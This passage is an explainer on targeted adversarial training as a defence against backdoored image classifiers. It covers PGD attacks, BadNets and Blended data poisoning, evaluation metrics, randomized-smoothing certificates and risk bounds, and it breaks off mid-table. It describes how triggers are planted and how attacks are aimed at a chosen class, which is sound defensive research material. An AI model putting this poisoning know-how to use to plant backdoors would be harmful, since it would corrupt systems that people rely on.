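# Targeted adversarial training with a known target label

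## Adversarial examples, backdoors and the defender's position

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool by training it on inputs altered to mislead it. The usual version counts any wrong answer as a failure, while targeted adversarial training counts only one wrong answer, the class the attacker wants. This suits a defender who knows, or can guess, which class that is. The main case is a backdoor attack, in which an attacker interferes with a model's training so that a secret pattern in the input makes the model output one chosen class, while the model works normally on other inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

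### Two kinds of adversarial example

A classifier takes an input *x*, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one score for each of *K* classes. These raw scores, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, which people usually read as probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

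The predicted label, $h(x)$, is the class with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so this class also has the highest logit.

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier *h* gets wrong because of a small change, often invisible to people. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) distinguish two attacker goals. If the true class is *y*, an untargeted adversarial example only has to satisfy $h(x_{adv}) \neq y$, while a targeted one must satisfy $h(x_{adv}) = t$ for a class *t* picked in advance, called the target label. In both cases the change must stay below some size ε, measured for instance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the $L_\infty$ norm) or by the Euclidean length of the whole change (the $L_2$ norm).

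Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". An untargeted attacker will probably settle for "dog", which means closing a gap of 2. An attacker who needs "truck" has to close a gap of 5, and may reach the limit on the size of the change first. Any change that reaches a wrong target label is also an untargeted success, but an untargeted success is guaranteed to reach the target only when there are two classes.

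Published success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks can be hard to compare. Dong and colleagues compute the untargeted rate over only the images that the classifier originally got right, but they compute the targeted rate over all test images, with a target drawn at random from the wrong classes for each image. A random target is also often harder to reach than one a real attacker would choose.

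### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, 𝒟 the data distribution, and *L* the loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. The perturbation set *S* contains all the changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change to each input. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that even the worst change does little harm. If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no attack that stays inside *S* can succeed, but this guarantee does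 not cover changes outside *S*.

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^{(i)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y) \right)$$

Each PGD step computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the permitted set around the original image, the projection Π moves it to the nearest permitted point. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step as large as the permitted set allows. The outer step then trains the model as usual on the altered images with their correct labels.

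PGD could miss a much worse perturbation, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar loss values, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The experiment supports PGD as a search method, though it cannot rule out an isolated peak that all the runs missed.

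To aim PGD at a target label, one puts *t* in place of *y* in the loss and reverses the sign of the step:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^{(i)} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, t) \right)$$

The search now lowers the loss for the class that the attacker wants, where before it raised the loss for the true class.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that an honestly trained model happens to have, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that someone adds deliberately. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a simple way to add one. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to each copy, such as a bright pixel in the corner, changes the copies' labels to the target label and puts them into the training set. The model then learns the backdoor through ordinary training, because the trigger predicts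 the false label very reliably.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, they trained a model to classify the first digit as the second when the trigger was present. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A buyer who tested such a model on clean validation data would see nothing wrong. They then backdoored a traffic-sign detector so that it classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

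*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes three ways a user can end up with a backdoored model. A user who downloads a poisoned dataset still controls the training and can inspect the data. A user who pays an outside platform to train the model loses that control, and one who downloads a finished model may know nothing about how it was trained. Each case gives the attacker more power and leaves the defender fewer options than the one before.

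In an all-to-one attack, the trigger sends images of every class to a single target label. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class. The usual rule is $t = (y+1) \bmod K$, with the classes numbered from 0, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and the last class wraps round to the first. An all-to-all backdoor is harder for the model, which must still recognise the true class before shifting it by one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the BadNets trigger succeeded on 93.79% of images in its all-to-one form and on 74.42% in its all-to-all form. All-to-all attacks are also awkward for defenders, because there is no single target label to find. Zhu and colleagues point out that defenders often cannot tell which kind of attack they are facing.

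Four attacks recur in the experiments. BadNets, as later papers use the name, pastes a small fixed patch over part of the image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the Blended attack, which mixes a whole pattern *k* into the image with weight α:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

One of their patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon. With 115 poisoned images added to a face-recognition system's training data, which was drawn from a collection of about 600,000 images, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the image as its trigger instead of an added pattern, because people are bad at noticing such warping. The Trojan attack starts from a trained model. The attacker computes a trigger that strongly excites a few chosen neurons, then retrains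 the model so that those neurons lead to the target label.

### What the defender has to work with

Most defences that use adversarial training against backdoors belong to the post-training setting. The defender has a backdoored model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, and must produce a purified model that ignores the trigger and loses little of its ordinary accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Wei and colleagues also extend their main method to a known target, for a defender who can estimate the label by some other means.

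Zhu and colleagues argue that the setting is realistic because an organisation may be unable to afford to train a model from scratch but still be able to fine-tune one from an untrusted source. Both papers follow the conventions of BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for backdoor research. By default, the attacker poisons 10% of the training data, and the defender gets a set of clean images 5% as large as the training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the defender gets 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. Zhu and colleagues also tested much smaller clean sets, down to 0.1%, or 50 images in total.

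A little more training on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor, because clean images never contain the trigger and so training on them does not penalise the model's response to it. The defence of Zhu and colleagues inserts one small trainable layer into the backdoored model and leaves the rest frozen. When they trained that layer only to classify clean images correctly, the Trojan trigger still worked 99.97% of the time and the Blended trigger 67.24%. The defender therefore needs a substitute for the missing trigger, which adversarial training may provide. A search for small changes that mislead the backdoored model may find some that act much as the trigger does, and the defender can then train the model to resist them.

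### How the experiments keep score

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. It excludes images that already belong to the target class, because the target label is correct for them. Some papers also report robust accuracy (R-ACC), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. A low ASR does not imply a high R-ACC, because the model can assign a triggered image to a class that is neither the target nor the true one.

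To combine the first two measures, both Wei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta \mathrm{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta \mathrm{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

ΔASR is the drop in attack success after the defence, and ΔACC is the drop in clean accuracy. DER runs from 0 to 1, though the results tables show it as a percentage. On CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, for example, the method of Wei and colleagues reduced ASR from 99.92% to 6.14% and clean accuracy from 93.47% to 90.96%. These drops of 0.9378 and 0.0251 give a DER of about 0.956.

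A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so a DER of 50 in a results table means the defence failed. Neural Cleanse scored 50 in the same Blended experiment. It first checks whether a model has a backdoor and returns the model unchanged if it finds none.

DER can also reward a defence that ruins the model. If a defence made the same Blended model put every CIFAR-10 image in one harmless class, ASR would fall to zero and clean accuracy to 10%, but the defence would score about 0.58, higher than leaving the model alone. DER ignores R-ACC too. Wei and colleagues report a pruning defence that cut one attack's ASR to 0.04% and scored a DER of 99.11%, yet the model still misclassified more than half of the triggered images.

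Ratings also can't be compared across attacks, because a defence can only remove the attack success that was there at the start. The all-to-all BadNets model had an initial ASR of 74.42%, so the highest possible rating against it is 87.21. Ratings in the high 80s are therefore close to the best possible for that attack. For an all-to-one attack with an initial ASR near 100%, the same rating would mean that the defence had left a good part of the backdoor working or had substantially reduced the model's accuracy.

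## Risk and safe distance when only one wrong class counts

The attack success rate measures the effect of one trigger, which the defender does not normally have. A defender with a set of clean images can still ask how many of them some permitted change would make the model misclassify. That number, and the distance an attacker has to move an image, depend a great deal on whether every wrong class counts or only the target label.

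### Two risks over the same images

Let $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ be the clean labelled images whose true class is not the target label *t*. Wei and colleagues define two risks on this set. The untargeted adversarial risk is

$$R_{adv}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}} \max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)\neq y]$$

and the targeted adversarial risk is

$$R_{tadv}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}} \max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)= t]$$

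The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The maximum is taken over the perturbation set *S*, so an image adds 1 to the sum if at least one permitted change makes the statement true. That change can differ from image to image.

Any change that moves one of these images into *t* also makes the classifier wrong, so $R_{tadv} \leq R_{adv}$. The gap can be wide. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images belong to class *t*, and that permitted changes can push 450 of the other 900 into some wrong class but only 90 into *t*. Then $R_{adv}$ is 50% and $R_{tadv}$ is 10%. If *S* contains the change that the trigger makes, the backdoor's success rate can't exceed 10% either.

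Like the attack success rate, both sums leave out images that already belong to *t*. Including them would distort the targeted risk, because *S* normally contains the zero change and every class-*t* image that the model classifies correctly would count as a successful attack. In the example, a model that recognised all 100 class-*t* images would have a targeted risk of 190 in 1,000, or 19%. The defender could bring it below 10% only by making the model worse at recognising *t*.

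Because it counts only one target, $R_{tadv}$ leaves out some real errors. In the example, it excludes the 360 images that are open to attack but cannot reach *t*. Suppose *t* is a speed-limit sign. If an attacker makes a stop sign look like a yield sign, the error counts towards $R_{adv}$ but not $R_{tadv}$. Making a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign counts towards neither, since both risks cover only images from outside class *t*. An image from outside *t* that the model gets wrong without any attack always counts towards $R_{adv}$, but it counts towards $R_{tadv}$ only if the model's answer is *t* or a permitted change can make it *t*.

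In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) call a classifier's property of not assigning a given wrong label to a given input "targeted robustness". They credit the idea to Gopinath and colleagues and note that it guarantees nothing about the other labels. They still consider it useful in practice because it is a weaker condition and so suits evaluations with limited resources.

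### How the single-target risks add up

A defender who is unsure of the target may want to compare the risks for several classes. The comparison needs a fixed set of images and can be misleading without one, because $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ changes with *t*. For example, if an attacker can push every image from outside class *t* into *t*, but cannot move any image that belongs to *t*, then $R_{tadv}$ is 100%, although with ten equal classes only 90% of all images are vulnerable.

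So fix *N* images from all the classes. For each image *x* and class *k*, let $a_k(x)$ be 1 if *k* is a wrong class for *x* and some change in *S* makes the classifier output *k*, and 0 otherwise. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if some change in *S* makes the classifier output any wrong class. A wrong answer is always some particular wrong class, so $a(x)$ is the largest of the $a_k(x)$. The largest of several zeros and ones is at least as big as each of them and no bigger than their sum:

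$$a_k(x) \;\leq\; a(x) \;\leq\; \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j(x)$$

Averaging over the *N* images gives

$$\max_k R_k \;\leq\; R \;\leq\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the share of the *N* images that an attacker can push into class *k*, and *R* is the share that an attacker can push into any wrong class. With ten classes of equal size, $R_k$ is 0.9 times the targeted risk that Wei and colleagues would compute for class *k*, because their denominator leaves out a tenth of the images.

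The left-hand inequality becomes an equality when an attacker can push every vulnerable image into the same class *t*. If 40 of 100 images are vulnerable and the attacker can push all 40 into *t*, then $R_t$ and *R* are both 40%, so knowing the target does not reduce the risk. A backdoored model may be close to this case, since the attacker has built a shortcut from every other class into one class.

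The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when each vulnerable image has only one wrong class within reach. If the 40 vulnerable images divide evenly among ten such classes, each $R_k$ is 4% and the sum is 40%. If an attacker could push each of the 40 into any of the nine wrong classes, the sum would be 360%, which is useless as a bound because a share can't exceed 100%.

Defending against every wrong class therefore protects against each single target, but a low risk for one target does not imply a low risk for the others. A defender can also bound the total risk *R* by adding up the single-target risks, but this works poorly when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, every image could be vulnerable even if the targeted risk for each class is only 0.1%. Since the *K* targeted risks add up to at least *R*, at least one of them must be *R*/*K* or more.

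### Distances in a linear classifier

When *S* consists of all changes up to some length ε, an image counts towards $R_{tadv}$ if the shortest change that produces *t* is no longer than ε. For a linear classifier, the geometry is simple enough to work out by hand how the length of this shortest change differs from the untargeted case.

A linear classifier gives class *k* the score $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ a constant. A change δ alters the gap between the true class *y* and class *k* by $(w_y - w_k)\cdot\delta$. The most efficient change points straight at the boundary where the two scores are equal, and it closes the gap by $\|w_y - w_k\|_2$ for each unit of length. The distance to that boundary is therefore

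$$d_k(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}$$

Suppose an image has three wrong classes:

| Wrong class | Score gap | Norm of the weight difference | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

An attacker who can make changes of length 1 can succeed in an untargeted attack, because class B is only 0.5 away, but cannot reach class A. If A is the target label, this image counts towards $R_{adv}$ but not towards $R_{tadv}$.

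The ranking by score also differs from the ranking by distance. A has a lower score than C but is closer, because each unit of movement closes the gap to A twice as fast as the gap to C. The class with the second-highest score is not necessarily the easiest to reach, and a low score for the target label does not by itself make the image safe.

The shortest of these distances is exactly how far an untargeted attacker must move the image, because crossing any boundary makes the answer wrong. For an attacker who needs class A, 1.5 is only a lower bound, because A must score higher than the other wrong classes as well as the true one.

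Suppose the change is (*u*, *v*) and every score is measured relative to the true class, which therefore always scores 0. A scores −3 + 2*u*, B scores −1 + 2*v* and C scores −2 + *v*, which gives the gaps and norms in the table. A change just over 1.5 in the *u* direction raises A above 0 while B stays at −1 and C at −2. The classifier then outputs A, so the lower bound equals the true distance in this case.

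If B instead scores −1 + 2*u*, its gap, norm and distance stay the same, but A is always 2 points behind B. No change of any length can then produce A, even though the boundary between A and the true class is still 1.5 away. In an intermediate case, B scores −1 + 1.2*u* + 1.6*v*. A move of 1.5 straight towards A raises B to 0.8, and the classifier outputs B. The shortest change that reaches A also moves away from B, to the point (1.5, −0.5), and has a length of about 1.58.

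So the pairwise distance is safe for a defender to use, because it may understate how far away the target is but never overstates it. The same argument works for a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, except that the denominator is the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of their Euclidean length.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and finding the exact distance usually takes too much computation. Wang and colleagues distinguish three figures for the untargeted distance. The exact radius is the length of the smallest change that alters the answer. A verification method gives a lower bound by proving that no shorter change can succeed. An attack gives an upper bound, because the exact radius can't be greater than the length of a successful change. All three have targeted versions, in which the change has to produce *t*.

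### Certified distances for neural networks

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove lower bounds for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the version now in general use in 2019. It replaces a classifier with a majority vote: the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If $q_k$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets class *k*, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, no change shorter than

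$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_y) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{k\neq y} q_k\Big)\right]$$

can alter a correct answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.01 becomes about −2.33.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies to one that overlaps the original. In the worst case, a change of length *d* lowers the true class's probability by *d*/σ on the normal scale and raises a rival class's by the same amount. The two probabilities are equal when *d* is σ times half their original difference on that scale.

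Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapt this to attacks that matter unequally. The defender fills in a cost matrix, whose entry $C_{jk}$ gives the harm from an attack that turns class *j* into class *k*. A zero means that the error does not matter. For a single wrong class *j*, their certified radius is

$$r_{pair}(x; j) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_y) - \Phi^{-1}(q_j)\right]$$

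The vote share of class *j* replaces the runner-up's. If several wrong classes matter, the formula uses the largest vote share among them. Xin and colleagues prove that the radius for one class is at least as large as the radius for a group containing it, which is at least as large as the standard radius.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the true class gets 60% of the votes, the runner-up 35% and the target label 1%. The inverse normal CDF converts these shares to 0.253, −0.385 and −2.326. The standard radius is 0.25 × 0.639, or about 0.16. The radius against the target is 0.25 × 2.580, or about 0.64, which is four times as large.

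The guarantee for the larger radius is weaker, because it only rules out *t* as the answer. At a distance of 0.64, the worst-case shares of the true class and the target meet at 15%, while the runner-up could have as much as 82%. The smoothed classifier may therefore well have changed its answer by then. As in the linear case, 0.64 is a lower bound, since the target would also have to overtake the runner-up.

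The defender can't compute the vote shares exactly, so they estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies. The usual method finds a lower confidence limit for the top class and assigns all the remaining votes to the runner-up. This gives a radius of only 0.13 in the example above, ignoring sampling error. Xin and colleagues instead count the target's votes separately. They use a lower confidence limit for the true class and an upper one for the target, each with error probability α/2, so both limits hold with probability at least 1 − α.

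The algorithm then returns the larger of the two radii. For a model with ordinary noise training, tested on images of cats, the usual estimate was the larger in 0.9% of cases when only one wrong class mattered and in 22.1% when all nine did. Each radius holds with confidence 1 − α by itself, but choosing the larger after seeing both can raise the chance of error to as much as 1.5α. A defender can correct for this by starting with a slightly smaller α.

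The same framework also directly bounds $R_{tadv}$. Xin and colleagues define a certified robust cost as the total cost of the errors that the certificates do not rule out within a distance ε, divided by the number of images for which some error is costly. If the cost matrix has a 1 for every attack that ends in *t* and a 0 everywhere else, this cost is the share of images in $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ whose certified distance from *t* is ε or less. Apart from sampling error, the smoothed classifier's $R_{tadv}$ cannot exceed that share.

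### What cost-sensitive training gains

The closest experiment is narrower because it fixes the true class as well as the target. In this single-pair setting on CIFAR-10, the only error that counts is classifying a cat as a dog. Xin and colleagues chose cats and dogs because they look alike and classifiers often confuse them. They used noise of 0.5 and counted a cat as protected if its certified distance from "dog" was more than 0.5. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 could alter one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

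Part of the gain comes from counting fewer kinds of error, which needs no new training. Using a model trained in the ordinary way on noisy images, Xin and colleagues could certify 22.3% of the cats against all nine wrong classes, 33.6% against bird, deer and dog together, and 50.4% against dog alone. All three figures are for the same model, which had an overall accuracy of 65.4%.

Their own training method, Margin-CS, raised the single-pair figure to 92.4%, with an overall accuracy of 67.3%. The training loss has three parts. Ordinary cross-entropy on noisy images keeps the model accurate. A second term enlarges the certified radius of images for which no error is costly, up to a threshold, and a third does the same for the costly pairs, weighted by cost. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so during training the method averages the softmax probabilities instead.

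Some of the improvement over ordinary training came from giving cats more weight. The best method that treated all errors alike reached 58.0%. When Xin and colleagues weighted cats more heavily in existing methods, the best result was 80.4%. Working on the radius itself raised this to 92.4%.

The paper defines the radius of a misclassified image as zero, so the model must have recognised at least 92.4% of the cats, but it classified only 67.3% of all images correctly. We cannot tell from the overall figure whether the model now classified more dogs as cats, an error that does not count in this setting.

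Training had less room to improve protection where the target was harder to confuse with the true class. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised object classes, the error that counted was classifying a gas pump as a church. Ordinary noise training already protected 88.5% of the gas pumps, and Margin-CS protected 94.7%. Giving robustness more weight can also reduce accuracy. Where any error on a cat counted, Xin and colleagues raised the weights on the two radius terms from 1 to 6. Certified robustness rose from 22% to 81%, but overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

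An earlier method by Zhang and Evans, from 2019, also certifies robustness under a cost matrix. It uses convex relaxation, which computes an outer limit on everything the network could output for a whole set of perturbed inputs. Xin and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 cats with noise of 0.25. In the single-pair setting, certified robustness was almost the same, at 93.5% for Margin-CS and 92.4% for Zhang and Evans, but overall accuracy was 80.9% against 61.2%. The accuracy gap was smaller, at 79.5% against 78.0%, when an error into one class cost ten times as much as errors into two others. The robust cost in that setting was 2.39 for Margin-CS and 2.78 for Zhang and Evans.

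Xin and colleagues concede that convex relaxation may give slightly tighter guarantees, but it scales poorly, and they could not run it on Imagenette or their medical images. Smoothing works on large images, but certifying every pair of classes takes computation that grows with the square of the number of classes. A defender who knows the one target class avoids most of that computation because each image needs only one radius.

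The medical image task was to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, and calling a malignant lesion benign was weighted ten times as heavily as the reverse. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the targeted radius of an image equals its standard radius. Any gain must therefore come from treating the two kinds of image differently. Margin-CS found 41.3% of the malignant lesions, compared with 15.0% for ordinary noise training, at almost the same overall accuracy.

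None of the CIFAR-10 settings in the main comparison matches $R_{tadv}$ exactly. In each setting, only one or two true classes count, and the number of wrong classes that count ranges from one to all nine. In an all-to-one backdoor, by contrast, every true class counts but only one wrong class does. The certificates cover that case without modification, but the training method has not been tested on it.

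### Whether targeted attacks are weaker

If an attacker could search *S* perfectly, a targeted attack could never succeed on more images than an untargeted one. Researchers still disagree about which kind is stronger. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, reports that Carlini and Wagner held in 2017 that targeted attacks are stronger, while Kurakin and colleagues found in 2018 that they are much weaker.

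Part of the disagreement comes from how the attacker picks the target. Lindqvist lists three conventions. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the easiest. In the average case, the attacker draws one at random. In the worst case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the hardest. In the linear example, an attacker limited to changes of length 1 always succeeds in the best case, by choosing B. The same attacker succeeds one time in three with a random target and never succeeds in the worst case.

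With perfect searches, the best case over all wrong classes is equivalent to an untargeted attack. The average case has a success rate of $\sum_k R_k/(K-1)$, which lies between $R/(K-1)$ and $R$. Calling targeted attacks "weaker" therefore means little without specifying which case is used. "Stronger" is also ambiguous, because an attacker who can choose the wrong answer has achieved more than one who only causes an error.

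Lindqvist tested targeted attacks, with random targets, on small, undefended classifiers. (The "Target Training" in the paper's title is a different kind of defence, which trains on duplicate images with extra labels.) The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 84.3% without an attack, 10.9% under untargeted PGD and 44.9% under targeted PGD. Lindqvist concludes, in agreement with Kurakin and colleagues, that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones.

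The PGD result is about what one would expect for random targets, but Lindqvist did not test the best case, so the result is not evidence about it. Accuracy can also overstate a targeted attack's success, because it falls whenever the classifier is wrong, even if the answer is not the chosen target. The same experiment included the targeted form of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that works and has no fixed limit on size. It left accuracy at 84.0%, and in a setting that permits larger changes it raised accuracy to 85.7%. An attack that improves an undefended classifier is probably not working as intended, so these figures are poor evidence about targeted attacks in general.

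### Many targeted attacks as one untargeted test

Targeted attacks can outperform untargeted ones because real searches are imperfect. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test of untargeted robustness. It combines four attacks, two of which target nine wrong classes in turn. An image counts as broken if any attack finds a change that makes the classifier wrong.

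The linear example shows why it can help to aim at one class at a time. In a version without class B, A scores −3 + 2*u* and C scores −2 + *v* relative to the true class, and the attacker can make changes up to a length of 1.75. An untargeted search that always raises the highest-scoring wrong class starts with C, moves in the *v* direction and gets stuck at the limit, where C is still at −0.25. Small steps from there do not help, because A is far behind at −3. A search aimed at A moves in the *u* direction and reaches 0.5, finding an adversarial example that the untargeted search missed.

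Random starting points can also get a search out of such a trap, so Croce and Hein gave the untargeted attacks five random restarts in their comparison. They aimed the targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form of their improved PGD attack left a lower accuracy than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 cases. The targeted form of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, did better in 29 of 32 cases, all on CIFAR-10.

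The difference varied between models. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under the improved PGD attack was 46.03% with the untargeted form and 44.28% with the targeted one. For a 2020 defence by Kim and Wang, the figures were 48.41% and 35.93%, so the untargeted attack had overstated its robustness by more than 12 points. Some of the targeted form's advantage may come from additional searching, since it used nine targets and the untargeted form used five restarts. On handwritten digits, the untargeted forms mostly did better, although a gradient-free attack in the ensemble did better than both.

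The other reason to use targets was to save time and memory. The untargeted form of FAB needs the gradients of all the class scores at every step, which takes too much of both with 100 or 1,000 classes. The targeted form needs only the boundary between the true class and one other, as in the formula for $d_k$, so with nine targets the work no longer grows with the number of classes. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet, where the test can miss an image that is vulnerable only to one of those.

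The choice of loss matters as well. When a model is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's targeted loss uses the logits directly:

$$L_t(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Here $z_{(i)}$ is the *i*-th largest logit. The numerator is the gap that the attacker has to close. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits, so a model does not look more robust just because all its logits are ten times as large. For one 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, the improved PGD attack left an accuracy of 79.67% with cross-entropy, 44.50% with the untargeted version of the new loss, and 41.16% with the targeted version. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy by about 35 points, and aiming at one class at a time lowered it by about three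 more.

Together, the four attacks brought accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 models without random components, and more than 10 points below it for 13 of them. For the model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell from 87.14% on clean images to 44.04% under attack. Its untargeted risk over the whole test set is therefore at least 55.96%, of which 12.86 points are mistakes it makes without any attack.

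A defender who cares about a single target *t* cannot use the risk measured by an untargeted attack as an upper bound on $R_{tadv}$. The true $R_{tadv}$ cannot exceed the true $R_{adv}$, but an attack gives only a lower bound on $R_{adv}$. An untargeted attack may also stop in a nearby class without trying to reach *t*. To estimate $R_{tadv}$, the defender has to aim the search at *t*, and to prove an upper bound, the defender needs a certificate.

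## How targeted risk bounds backdoor success

A defender removing a backdoor wants the purified model to make few errors on clean images and to ignore the trigger. Wei and colleagues write this as minimising the clean error plus a weight λ times the backdoor risk. The defender cannot compute the backdoor risk without the trigger, so they have to minimise an upper bound on it instead. Both adversarial risks from the previous section are upper bounds if the trigger's changes lie in *S*. The targeted risk is the tighter bound, and comparing the purified model with the backdoored one tightens both.

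### The basic bound

Let $x_\Delta$ be the image *x* after the attacker has added the trigger. The backdoor risk of a classifier *h* is

$$R_{bd}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}} \mathbb{1}[h(x_\Delta)=t]$$

This is the attack success rate on the defender's clean images. The bound's one assumption is that the change $x_\Delta - x$ belongs to *S* for every image in $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$.

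Take any image in $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$ on which the trigger works, so that $h(x_\Delta)=t$. The change $\delta = x_\Delta - x$ is in *S* and gives $h(x+\delta)=t$, so the image also counts towards $R_{tadv}$. All three risks divide by the same number of images, and the previous section showed that $R_{tadv}$ can't exceed $R_{adv}$, so

$$R_{bd}(h) \;\leq\; R_{tadv}(h) \;\leq\; R_{adv}(h)$$

The proof uses only the size and kind of change the trigger makes, so it holds however the attacker designed the trigger and whether or not the defender finds it. It therefore covers any other trigger for the same target whose changes lie in *S*, including one the attacker invents after the defence.

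In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the Blended attack meets the assumption. They mix the pattern *k* into the image with weight 0.2, so the trigger changes each pixel value by $0.2(k-x)$. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the change is never more than 0.2, the limit they set for *S*.

The untargeted bound can be very loose. Wei and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training for 100 epochs (passes through the clean data) on a model with a Blended backdoor that classified Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. They report a gap of 96.41 percentage points between the adversarial risk and the backdoor risk. Both risks lie between 0 and 100%, so the adversarial risk was at least 96.41% and the backdoor risk was at most 3.59%. The bound was correct but gave almost no information about the backdoor.

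The gap must have opened during training, because $R_{tadv}$ and $R_{adv}$ both start out as tight bounds. In Wei and colleagues' main experiments with the same attack, dataset and network, the trigger worked on 99.71% of images before any defence, so the backdoor risk was within 0.3 percentage points of its maximum. The bounds become loose if training removes the backdoor faster than it removes the model's other weaknesses. Wei and colleagues blame the gap for a large loss of accuracy and a fluctuating backdoor risk, and they argue that many of the adversarial examples in ordinary training do nothing to remove the backdoor.

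### Which adversarial examples can carry the old backdoor

Let $h_{bd}$ be the backdoored model as the defender received it, and *h* the purified model. Wei and colleagues sort the adversarial examples of *h* into three types by showing the same altered image to $h_{bd}$:

| Type | Backdoored model's answer | Purified model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| I | A wrong class | The same wrong class |
| II | The true class | A wrong class |
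| III | A wrong class | A different wrong class |

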